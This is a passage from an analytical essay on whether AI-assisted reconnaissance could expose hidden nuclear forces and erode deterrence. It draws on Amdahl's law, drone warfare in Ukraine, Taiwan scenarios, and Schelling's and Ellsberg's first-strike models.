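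| Production and launch | 31–51% | Technicians, manufacturing engineers, materials and components |

If AI eliminated the first two categories, the companies' costs would fall to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 percent.

Pimpale replies that many components are expensive for the same reason as the finished product. A star tracker, the sensor a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing costs, which the manufacturer has to recover from a small number of sales. Military suppliers also pay for extra paperwork and for workers with security clearances, while an AI system would need clearance only once.

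This argument is a good one when orders are small. But a state buying thousands of satellites would spread the design and testing costs over many units, so mass production would provide much of the saving without AI. A rival with large factories could save money the same way. Pimpale also cites a 2021 index that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. The index measures how closely an industry's work matches what AI can do, which is only loosely related to how much cheaper a satellite would become.

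Launch costs further limit the savings. Lair and colleagues' total comes to about $4.3 million per interceptor, but only $1.3 million of that is for the interceptor itself. If AI made the interceptors ten times cheaper but launch prices stayed the same, the total would fall by only 27 percent. Cheaper rockets would help more, and launch prices were falling long before AI could do much engineering.

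### How much time AI could save

Building and testing hardware also takes time. In a longer essay, Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. This is an example of Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of a project's time that AI can shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. Suppose a new sensor takes ten years to develop, and 70 percent of that time goes to design, programming and analysis. If AI does those tasks ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 years. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes three years because of the factories, launches and sea trials. AI might shorten those stages too, for example by replacing some trials with simulations, but someone would still have to check the simulations against the real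 ocean.

The evidence from 2026 is strongest in fields where a computer can check the answer. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the longer essay, Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day tasks independently in the early 2030s, which may be too cautious.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, explain why it matters that ideas can be tested cheaply. A team of experts might spend $1 million developing one promising but unlikely idea for breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, so a tiny chance of success per idea would be enough. The paper lists new ways to identify underwater vehicles among the problems suited to this approach.

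AI can speed up only some of the work of improving submarine detection. It can test new sonar software on thousands of recordings in a few minutes, but navies have few recordings of their rivals' quietest submarines. Someone also has to test a new hydrophone or laser at sea, in different seasons and waters, against a real submarine. Faster AI research would therefore probably improve the software for existing sensors first and produce new kinds of sensor later.

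Sudden progress in the physical sciences is possible, though. Between 1994 and 2016, according to Generous and colleagues, accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to match what Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved a few years later. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a comparable collection of data on hidden submarines.

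*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster by 2030. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. In this scenario, before the last submarine is first deployed, sensing would be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

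Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. They say the case for AI substantially advancing science gets stronger every day, but there are very few measurements of its effect and no sound way to project it forward. Their interviews with national security leaders also raised doubts about how fast armed forces could absorb new technology. Former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig pointed out that a military that can't adopt AI won't benefit from it, however much it has to offer.

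A century of research would not necessarily make submarines easy to find. A submarine's magnetic signal, for example, fades so quickly with distance that a sensor 1,000 times more sensitive would extend detection range only tenfold. Pruet and colleagues note that AI is helping scientists look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors easier to use at sea. Researchers have not confirmed any breakthroughs.

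Pimpale's proposals face similar limits. Pimpale cites laser satellites that could detect submarines within 200 meters of the surface, but making such satellites cheaper wouldn't change how little light returns from that depth. Pimpale also expects AI to solve autonomous operation for underwater drones, but Stefanick's figures suggest that storing enough energy is harder. AI would help these drones more if it found a much better battery. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026) concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent, at least for now.

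OpenAI's scenario is more convincing as a warning about procurement. Even if AI made sensing research only three times faster, the ten years it can take to build a submarine would bring 30 years of progress in sensing at today's pace. A navy that commits to a design now has to hope that software, decoys and changes in tactics can keep its submarines hidden for decades.

### Whether AI would help the hider as much

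Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect deterrence to survive even large advances in AI. They argue in the 80,000 Hours interview that the hider can use cheap countermeasures without matching the seeker's AI, and that a leader would have doubts about ordering an attack that nobody could fully test. Armed forces would also need time to check the technology, change their plans and train people.

Winter-Levy points out that the United States didn't attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That is some evidence that norms and politics restrain leaders who have an advantage, although this advantage was smaller than it sounds because the early American stockpile was small.

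The argument from doubt also depends on AI's track record. A president would have good reason to be skeptical the first time a new system appeared to have found every Chinese launcher. After five years of correct predictions about where launchers would appear, the president might find it harder to distrust the system, even though it had never been tested against a fully dispersed force. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves say that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion.

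Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that nuclear weapons are old, simple and not networked, so an attacker can't hack them directly. An attacker might still be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders. Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether deterrence would survive, but warn against assuming that advanced AI would have no limits.

Edward Geist of the think tank RAND goes further in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, arguing that AI would be most useful to the hider. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains Geist's two main objections to the idea that enough sensors and computing power could reveal everything.

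Data can be wrong or deliberately false. To decide which reports to ignore, the software needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and more reports from the same sensors may not provide one. If a convincing dummy launcher leaves a real base and drives to a real hiding place, extra pictures of it can make the software more confident that the launcher is real.

Geist's other objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires as it gets larger. Suppose a radar records 20 moving dots in one image and 20 in the next. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to pair them up, but a standard algorithm can quickly find the pairing that best fits a given scoring rule. For three or more images, no known method finds the best match quickly in every case. Extra images can therefore help rule out wrong matches but also make the right one harder to compute.

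Lin notes two ways around this. The hardest cases may be rare in practice, and software can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computing. Both matter because a search program doesn't have to solve every conceivable tracking problem. But the hider can create hard cases on purpose, for example by sending several similar trucks through the same junction. A nearly optimal answer may also miss a few launchers, which matters much more in a disarming strike than in an ordinary air campaign.

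The complexity argument is a weak reason to expect AI to fail, since it doesn't show that real searches are too hard to compute. The argument about false data is stronger. Optimistic predictions about sensors have also been wrong before. In 1996 the US Air Force chief of staff, Ronald Fogleman, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. In 2026, after that period had ended, many Iranian launchers survived weeks of searching.

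AI could also help produce the deception. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), an article in War on the Rocks, argues that misdirection technologies are winning. It proposes "fog of war machines", automated planners that would make an enemy's information less reliable. For instance, a military could mix AI-generated fakes into its real radio traffic so that the enemy had fewer genuine examples for training its software. Karadeniz (2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes machines that combine deepfakes with false signals and radar deception.

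For mobile missiles, such a system might direct 100 real launchers and 1,000 dummies. It could make the dummies stop for fuel, send radio messages and break down as often as the real ones. A human staff would struggle to coordinate this for weeks without creating a pattern that gave the dummies away. The deception would not have to work very often. If misses were independent, raising an attacker's chance of missing each real launcher from 0.1 percent to 1 percent would cut the chance of destroying all 100 from 90 percent to 37 percent.

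Press expects more data to favor the searcher. That makes sense if crews behave much as they did before, but a good deception system would keep changing their behavior and adding false examples to the data. AI can generate a fake radio message at almost no cost, but the hider also needs physical decoys, and building a dummy 50-ton truck is still expensive. Each new kind of sensor gives the hider something else to imitate, and a dummy that looks right on radar may have the wrong weight or heat.

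Lin thinks the hider has an advantage in testing, because it knows its own forces and can try countermeasures against a simulated attack. The attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be. But the simulation has to include the attacker's secret software, and a hider with much weaker AI might badly underestimate it. AI therefore probably favors the hider when the two sides have similar AI, and less clearly when one side is far ahead.

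RAND analysts also see value in deception for conventional war. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which Geist co-wrote, recommends that the American military use AI for deception and to field more weapons, among other things.

### How long a lead would have to last

Winter-Levy says the critical comparison is between how fast AI progress gives one state an advantage and how fast its rivals adapt. The time during which the rival is exposed is roughly:

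window = time to notice + time to respond − time to field

The time to field is how long the leader takes to put its new system into use. The hider's response time is counted from the same starting point, but the hider can respond only after it notices. The table gives three examples with invented times, except for the 11-year response, which is based on the construction of the first Columbia-class submarine.

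| Leader's advance and hider's response | Time to field | Time to notice | Time to respond | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar constellation, answered with covers and decoys | 3 years | 1 year | 1 year | None |
| Better software for existing satellites, answered with covers and decoys | 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| Underwater drones, answered with a new class of submarine | 5 years | 1 year | 11 years | 7 years |

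The submarine owner could shorten the last window by using jammers or patrolling in better-defended waters. The leader could reopen a closed window by updating its software. Pimpale expects the side with better AI to go through these cycles faster.

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into the ability to disarm a rival, and puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China could start using comparable AI for its own defenses long before the United States was able to disarm it. Pimpale thinks the gap could widen, because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop ideas leaking between companies.

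States without strong AI are in a weaker position. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop better protection, which only helps states that can use the time. It predicts that China will keep up well enough to leave an American attacker unacceptably uncertain of success. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, and smaller nuclear states share that weakness and have fewer weapons. This outlook may be too pessimistic for the near term, since Russia can dig tunnels and build decoys without advanced AI. It is more plausible over several decades, when Russia might need new submarines and sensors that it could no longer design competitively.

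The hider's biggest problem may be noticing the advance. Thousands of new satellites or drones would be hard to miss, and the hider could start responding while the leader was still building them. But as Winter-Levy notes, a sudden improvement in how AI processes data from existing sensors might leave no visible trace. As a precedent, Pruet and colleagues mention that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key encryption and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature.

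Stanciuc (2026) reports, in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, that a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies found military researchers worried that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles. A worried military can vary its launchers' routes and build decoys without waiting for proof of the threat, but choosing the right precautions is harder if it doesn't know which signs give its launchers away.

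The state that is ahead may not know how large its lead is either. Better scores on AI tests would be weak evidence that its sensors could find every submarine, and the rival might have secret countermeasures. To show that it could find 99 percent of launchers, the state would need roughly 300 successful tests in a row. At one test a day, that would take ten months, and it might lose its advantage at any time.

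Pimpale describes two ways to use such a lead. The leading country could prepare in secret and attack without warning, perhaps disguising weapons in orbit as a data center. In peacetime most launchers are in their garrisons, so it might have to find only a few submarines at sea. But a single spy could expose the plan, and the rival could make the attack much harder by always keeping some launchers dispersed. The leading country could instead reveal its capability and hope the rival gave in without a war. To be believed, it would have to reveal enough for the rival to start working on a defense.

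## When conventional forces can be found

Conventional forces deter by denial, so an attacker can gain a lot by destroying only half of them. A model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published around the start of the First World War gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes that the surviving units on each side keep destroying enemy units at a steady rate. If they can see and aim at individual targets, then:

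fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Suppose two equally good forces have 100 launchers each, and one side destroys 50 of the other's in a surprise attack. If they then fight to the finish, the side that struck first wins with about 87 launchers left (√(100² − 50²)). For the fight to be even, each of the other side's remaining launchers would have to become four times as effective.

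If the two sides can't see individual targets and fire blindly into an area, a side's strength is proportional to its number of units, not to the square of that number. The same surprise attack then leaves the winner with only 50 launchers. Better reconnaissance replaces blind fire with aimed fire, which makes a surprise attack easier and early losses more important. Lanchester's equations have fit real battles poorly, partly because they leave out terrain and morale, so these numbers show only the direction of the effect.

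Reconnaissance also makes the defender's remaining weapons more effective, since an invader has to move in the open. If a clear view of the invasion force made each of the defender's launchers four times as effective, that would offset the loss of half of them. Which effect is larger depends on who has to move and who can shoot first. A defender whose launchers are well hidden when the war starts gains a lot when both sides have better sensors, while one that keeps its aircraft on a few known runways may lose them before it can act on what its own sensors detect.

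### What drones did to massed attacks in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has the most heavily tested battlefield reconnaissance network in the world. Its main software, Delta, combines drone video, satellite data, intercepted signals, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports into one shared picture (Zagorodnyuk, 2026), so a drone crew can attack a target that somebody else found. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defense minister from 2019 to 2020, says the time from sighting to strike has fallen to minutes and sometimes seconds.

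AI is only one reason for that speed. Cheap drones and broadband internet at the front probably matter more, and Zagorodnyuk writes that human operators still supply most of the "intelligence" behind drone warfare. AI's contribution is easier to see in newer weapons such as the Hornet, an American-made attack drone with a range of 150 km. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, reports that Russian military bloggers say the Hornet's AI and satellite link let it operate despite jamming. By May 2026, Ukrainian drones were hitting Russian vehicles more than 160 km behind the front.

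Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the area near the front where drones threaten anything that moves. It was 3 to 5 km deep in 2023 and 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?*. The Institute for the Study of War put it at 15 to 25 km in May 2026, and a Hoover Institution article gives 20 to 50 km. A vehicle column at 20 km/h crosses a 4 km zone in 12 minutes but needs an hour to cross 20 km. If the defender takes 10 minutes to strike after each sighting, it has time for about one round of strikes in the narrow zone and six in the wide one. If it takes two minutes, it has time for 30 rounds in the wide zone.

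Neither army could mass troops or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Russia turned mainly to infiltration, sending one to three soldiers at a time to slip past Ukrainian positions and gather behind them. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk. In the first four months of 2026, Russian forces advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometers a day, compared with 9.8 a year earlier, not counting areas they had only infiltrated. In the Donetsk region, they lost about 316 soldiers for each square kilometer gained in early 2026, compared with roughly 120 a year before, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian recruit reaches the front. Thirty minutes later, the drones find him*.

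CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026) reports that Russian bloggers estimated an average survival time of 20 to 35 minutes for soldiers reaching certain parts of the front. The estimate is unreliable because it isn't based on a proper count, and it describes the worst parts of the front.

### How the armies adapted

Both armies spread out. According to the Hoover article, fewer than 200 soldiers typically hold a square kilometer of the active front, and only 10 to 30 of them are infantry on the line at any moment. Ukraine has hung nets over supply roads to stop drones. It also uses ground robots to carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. The robots completed more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026).

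Dispersal protects soldiers but makes breaking through enemy lines much harder. In Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025), the Russian military analyst Ruslan Pukhov argues that concealment and dispersal have replaced concentration, and that deep armored attacks are impossible until one side wins complete drone superiority. A defender can therefore use sensors to stop an invasion without finding and destroying most of the invading army. Forcing the army to split into groups too small to take much ground may be enough.

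Decoys worked early in the war. In 2022 Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden dummies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Decoys are especially useful against expensive missiles that the attacker can't call back. They are probably less useful against cheap drones, because the pilot can fly closer for a second look and losing one drone to a dummy costs the attacker little.

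Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Russia and Ukraine responded by flying some drones on long fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming can't affect. AI that recognizes targets or navigates by itself also reduces the need for a link. Cutting off communications still helped Ukraine. SpaceX blocked Russian forces from using its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine on February 1, 2026, and the Institute for the Study of War says Russian drone crews had to switch to antennas that were easier to spot and hit.

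During 2026 Ukraine also showed that an army can attack through a kill zone if it blinds the other side first. The Dutch group Oryx confirmed from images that Ukraine destroyed 77 Russian surface-to-air missile systems and 23 radar stations in 2025. Ukrainian forces then attacked the drone crews, striking 117 launch positions in one 24-hour period in May 2026. A Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine flew 300 to 400 drones at once over one small sector during an earlier attack. In March, Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions, which the Institute for the Study of War says would have been impossible a year earlier.

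By late October, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had retaken more than 800 square kilometers in one of three offensives, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. In another, soldiers traveled more than 15 km through tunnels and came up behind Russian positions. Drones did not detect them, which shows that sensors don't reach every part of even a closely watched battlefield.

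The war in Ukraine is much better evidence about defense than about deterrence. Denial deters only an attacker that expects to fail, and Russia expected a quick victory in 2022. It has kept attacking since, losing hundreds of soldiers for each square kilometer it gains. Future invaders may conclude from the war that an invasion would fail, or that they would do better than Russia.

### Revolution or continuation?

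Military historians use "revolution in military affairs" for rare periods when new technology makes established ways of fighting stop working. Zagorodnyuk thinks one is happening now. Western armies plan to win control of the air and then move on the ground under that protection. In Ukraine, an air force could in principle keep enemy jets away and still face thousands of drones flying tens or hundreds of meters up. Precision weapons used to be scarce and expensive, but Ukraine reportedly built and used 4 million drones in 2025. Zagorodnyuk says drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause more than 80 percent of Russian casualties.

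Earlier revolutions mostly helped attackers, but Zagorodnyuk thinks the current one favors defenders, at least for now. If he is right and the advantage lasts, conventional deterrence should get stronger.

Salinas and LeVay disagree in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), although they argued the opposite in 2025. They compare drones to medieval knights, who in their account dominated Europe's battlefields because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry no longer existed. The knights' advantage shrank once the Swiss began training dense formations of pikemen. Drones likewise do well in Ukraine, they argue, because Russia has never managed to coordinate its infantry, armor and air force. They argue that an army that moved fast and controlled the air would overrun the drone crews or bomb them. They also point out that large forces equipped with drones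 have not yet fought each other in the open, before either side had dug in.

There is some historical support for their caution. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's list of inventions whose effects military thinkers at first overestimated, including the machine gun, the torpedo and the airplane. But all three eventually changed warfare, so the list is a better reason to avoid hurrying than to doubt that drones will change warfare too.

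Russian incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Ukraine couldn't mass its forces near the front either. Salinas and LeVay could reply that neither country controls the air. Events in 2026 partly fit both arguments. Ukrainian armor began moving again after a careful campaign against air defenses and drone crews, much as Salinas and LeVay would predict, but drones carried out most of that campaign. In May, the Institute for the Study of War still judged both armies incapable of maneuver on a larger scale.

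An invader with a powerful modern air force might suppress a defender's drones much faster than Ukraine or Russia has. China has such an air force, so Taiwan can't assume that a war there would follow the Ukrainian pattern.

### Ships, bases and launchers in the western Pacific

An invasion of Taiwan would expose the attacker even more than a land war does. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest point, so a ship moving at 28 km/h would take more than four and a half hours to cross it, without cover. Loading the fleet would take much longer, in ports that satellites photograph every day. Sensors therefore help Taiwan and the United States a great deal, provided that their forces still have weapons to fire when the fleet sails.

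China has prepared to destroy those weapons first. Bracken writes that while the United States hunts for missiles in countries such as North Korea, China hunts mainly for ships and aircraft. *So What?* (2025), by Jonathan Caverley, breaks the targeting of an American aircraft carrier into finding it, fixing its position and destroying it. It concludes that China's satellites and other space systems would contribute more to this than any territory, including Taiwan. China has never tried the whole system in combat.

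A carrier is much bigger than a launcher truck, but it moves faster and isn't confined to roads. At 55 km/h, it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,400 square kilometers half an hour after a satellite detected it. A conventional warhead has to hit the ship itself, so the missile needs either a sensor that can search that area or a newer position sent to it during its flight. AI could help by recognizing the carrier among merchant ships and predicting its course. The carrier's escorts would jam radars, launch decoys and try to shoot the missiles down.

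**Air bases.** China can find an air base without AI. The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* examines China's PCH-191 rocket launcher, which can fire large missiles about 500 km and land half of them within 10 to 30 meters of the target. It assumes that China would assign three brigades of 12 launchers each to Taiwan's airfields, and that each launcher would fire two missiles and then reload two or three times. That comes to 216 to 288 missiles, on top of China's other missiles and rockets. The Mitchell Institute's *Fighting the Air Base* (2024) warns that China could win an air war without much air combat by destroying American runways, fuel and parked aircraft.

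A War on the Rocks article objects that such analyses treat a base as either open or closed. Crews repair runways and move aircraft to other airfields, so the attacker has to keep checking the results of its last strike before it fires more missiles. Against bases, better reconnaissance would help China most by speeding up these checks. If software could detect within minutes that a runway had reopened, or identify the small airfield the fighters had moved to, China would waste fewer missiles and the defenders would have less time to fly.

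**Mobile launchers.** The United States has tried to depend less on bases by sending small units with truck-mounted anti-ship missiles to islands in the region. A full Marine battery has 18 launchers with two missiles each, according to Naval News' *U.S. Stations Marine Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific*. The launchers are uncrewed, and other vehicles with guns and short-range missiles protect them from drones. A proposed order would give Taiwan 82 American HIMARS rocket launchers. The U.S. Army War College's *Frustrating the Fait Accompli* says these can operate from dispersed locations, which limits China's ability to target them.

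RAND's *Employing Land-Based Anti-Ship Missiles in the Western Pacific* likewise called such launchers mobile and relatively easy to conceal. That is less certain now. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) treats it as an open question whether the new American launcher units would survive, and argues that countering Chinese reconnaissance may prove crucial. The study, published in the Naval War College Review, models how quickly units within reach of Chinese forces would lose launchers and how many would survive.

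Launchers are much easier to find on small islands. An island of 100 square kilometers contains only 10,000 tiles that are 100 meters across. Software that wrongly flags one tile in 10,000 would produce about one false alert per sweep of the island, compared with about 10,000 over a deployment area the size of Egypt. An analyst could check the whole island by eye. Launcher crews would then have to rely on buildings, caves, tree cover and decoys, and the island may not have many of those.

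The table shows how many of a battery's 18 launchers would survive on average if each had the same chance of being lost every day. The daily loss rates are invented.

| Daily chance of losing each launcher | Left after 7 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| 5% | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 1 |

China would therefore gain by hunting launchers for a few weeks before sending its fleet. But a long hunt would give the United States time to bring in more forces. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, thinks China might instead try to take Taiwan before enough American forces could arrive. In that case the launchers would have to survive for days rather than weeks. Better reconnaissance would ease this tradeoff by letting China destroy more launchers in the same time.

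Crews' behavior may matter as much as the sensors. Lyle Goldstein, a specialist on China's military, warned in Defense Priorities' *Taiwanese missile units are giving away their positions to China* (2024) that mobile missiles could be at least as visible and vulnerable as tanks and fighter jets if their crews don't operate them intelligently.

Both sides would also attack each other's sensors. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* recommends that the United States buy many cheap drones and small satellites, so that its network can keep working after losses, and invest more in disrupting China's. Large constellations are harder to disable than a few expensive satellites, as an article in Lawfare also argues. They would help the defenders track an invasion fleet, but if China builds them too, American launchers and ships will have fewer chances to move unseen.

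Better reconnaissance probably makes an invasion of Taiwan harder once China's ships are at sea but also increases what China could gain from a surprise attack before they sail. Taiwan and the United States can reduce that gain by relying less on large bases and keeping more missiles hidden near the strait before a war starts. If most of their weapons would survive the first day, China would gain little from surprise and would still have to bring its fleet across in full view.

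### When the search turns up nuclear weapons

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy the DF-26 launchers that threaten its ships and bases. Shugart (2021) told a US congressional commission that the Pentagon's count of these launchers had more than doubled in a single year, and that crews can swap one type of warhead for another. About a third of China's launchers have a nuclear role, so if American forces destroyed ten without knowing which were nuclear, the chance that none of the ten had a nuclear role would be less than 2 percent.

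This is an example of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share vehicles, bases, sensors or communications, so attacking one threatens the other. China stores most of its nuclear warheads separately, so the destroyed launchers might have carried only conventional missiles. But Chinese leaders would still see their nuclear force shrinking, and they might not know whether the United States intended this.

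Submarines create the same problem. American attack submarines would hunt Chinese ones to protect aircraft carriers, and operators may detect a nuclear-powered submarine from a faint sound on a sonar array before they can tell whether it carries nuclear missiles. Chinese attack submarines and surface ships also help guard China's missile submarines in home waters. Sinking these guards for purely conventional reasons would make the missile submarines easier to find.

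Sensors and software also entangle conventional and nuclear forces. Bracken describes the hunt for conventional mobile missiles as "spilling over into the nuclear arena", because a system trained to track one kind of launcher can track another. A radar constellation that the United States bought to protect its carriers from DF-26s would also pass over China's intercontinental missiles, and China could not tell from the satellites' orbits which launchers the Americans most wanted to find. Bracken thinks no nuclear power has seriously analyzed the long-term consequences of this, because each is focused on not falling behind.

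Conventional weapons can also destroy nuclear forces directly. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones its agents had smuggled into the country in trucks. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* gives the number of drones as 117 and lists five target bases. The drones reached four of them. A truck apparently bound for the fifth, in Russia's Far East, reportedly caught fire on the way, according to Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

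Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that, by Ukraine's account, these included some that Russia uses for nuclear command and control. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that Ukrainian government sources put the number destroyed at 13 or more. Zelenskyy claimed that 34 percent of Russia's bombers that carry cruise missiles were damaged. Analysts at Jane's, a defense intelligence company, confirmed that at least 22 aircraft were destroyed or heavily damaged.

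The attack provides little evidence about AI's ability to find hidden weapons, because the bombers were parked in the open at well-known airfields. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, told Meduza that Ukraine probably needed no special intelligence. The attack did show that a country without nuclear weapons could destroy part of a nuclear power's arsenal with cheap drones. It was also a clear case of entanglement, since Russia had been using the same bombers to launch conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones had attacked radar sites that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles, and Podvig suspects that the United States then hinted to Ukraine to be careful with such targets.

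Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An Atlantic Council article concludes that strategists have exaggerated the risk of nuclear escalation from conventional attacks, while the Stanford article predicts a crisis in strategic stability. The Atlantic Council's conclusion is reasonable for attacks like this one, but it rests on an unusual case. The attack did not touch Russia's missiles and submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If the United States had destroyed the same aircraft, Russian commanders would have had to consider whether American missiles were coming next.

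## First-strike incentives and how nuclear states are responding

A commander who thinks enemy missiles are about to arrive has a reason to fire first, even without wanting a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether this fear could lead two rational enemies to attack each other. A later version (Schelling, 1980) begins with an armed homeowner who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he expects the other to, and each knows the other may be thinking the same thing.

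Two nuclear states each have an incentive to strike first if doing so can destroy the other's ability to retaliate. If both could still retaliate after an attack, neither would gain much by going first. Schelling therefore cared less about whether two arsenals were equal than about whether each could survive a first strike.

### When striking first looks better

Suppose a state would suffer damage D1 if it struck first, D2 if the enemy struck first, and nothing if nobody struck. If its leaders believe the enemy will attack with probability p, waiting costs them p × D2 on average. Striking first therefore looks better when:

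p > D1 ÷ D2

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". When most of the enemy's weapons are hidden, striking first may do little to protect the attacker. If D1 is 90 and D2 is 100, for example, leaders would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an attack was coming before a first strike made sense. If AI reconnaissance exposed enough weapons to cut D1 to 30, with D2 still at 100, the threshold would fall to 30 percent. A leader who saw a 50 percent chance of an enemy attack would then strike first instead of waiting.

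Ellsberg used the idea to show how a new weapon can make its owner less safe. One option at the time was to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. Soviet forces could easily destroy them, so they would do little to deter a surprise attack. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first, so Soviet leaders would have more to lose by waiting. Large radar constellations may have a similar effect, because they are most useful to a side that attacks before the enemy can jam or destroy them.

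The model leaves out several things that matter in a real crisis. To begin with, avoiding nuclear war may still be costly, for example if the state is losing a conventional war. If D0 is the cost of waiting when no nuclear attack comes, the threshold becomes:

threshold = (D1 − D0) ÷ (D2 − D0)

If losing the conventional war counts as 20, the same improvement in reconnaissance cuts the threshold from about 88 percent to about 13 percent. If losing counts as more than 30, leaders would prefer to strike even if they were sure the enemy would not. The same sensors are therefore much more dangerous during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

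D1 is also an average, so it can hide how risky a choice is. A 70 percent chance of escaping all damage and a 30 percent chance of suffering 100 average out to 30, but many leaders would refuse those odds, especially for an attack that nobody could rehearse. Leaders also have more than two choices, since they can disperse their forces, negotiate or back down. Powell (2014), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that remain completely stable even though striking first has an advantage. A first-strike advantage is therefore not enough to cause a war unless leaders also think that war is likely and that they have no better way out.

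The argument applies better to a state searching for enemy weapons than to one hiding its own. A state with excellent reconnaissance can reduce its own losses by destroying enemy weapons before they launch. A weaker state that fires its few missiles first may destroy little of the stronger state's arsenal and would still suffer almost full retaliation. If its D1 is 95 and its D2 is 100, its threshold is 95 percent. The familiar warning that exposed states must "use them or lose them" therefore exaggerates their reasons to start a nuclear war. They have much better reasons to prepare to fire quickly once an attack begins, or to attack the satellites used to find their launchers.

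### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling found that mutual fear does not grow if both sides calculate calmly and know the same facts, even though each side worries about the other's worries. In one example, he gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering such an attack −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side some chance of attacking for no good reason, perhaps by accident or because its leader was irrational.

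With these values, the threshold is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally, neither has a good reason to attack deliberately, and each knows this about the other, so fear adds nothing to the original danger. If that chance is 80 percent for just one side, the other will attack preemptively. The more irrational side can foresee this, so it attacks too, and war is certain.

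Two perfectly rational decision-makers would not enter a gradual spiral of mutual fear. Schelling suggested that one could arise with nervous individuals, groups that decide by vote, or leaders who depend on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Leaders who become more afraid of surprise will accept weaker evidence of an attack. This makes them more likely to launch by mistake, which gives the other side a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

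Suppose each side begins a crisis with a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake, and adds k percentage points for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both then end up at:

final chance = starting chance ÷ (1 − k)

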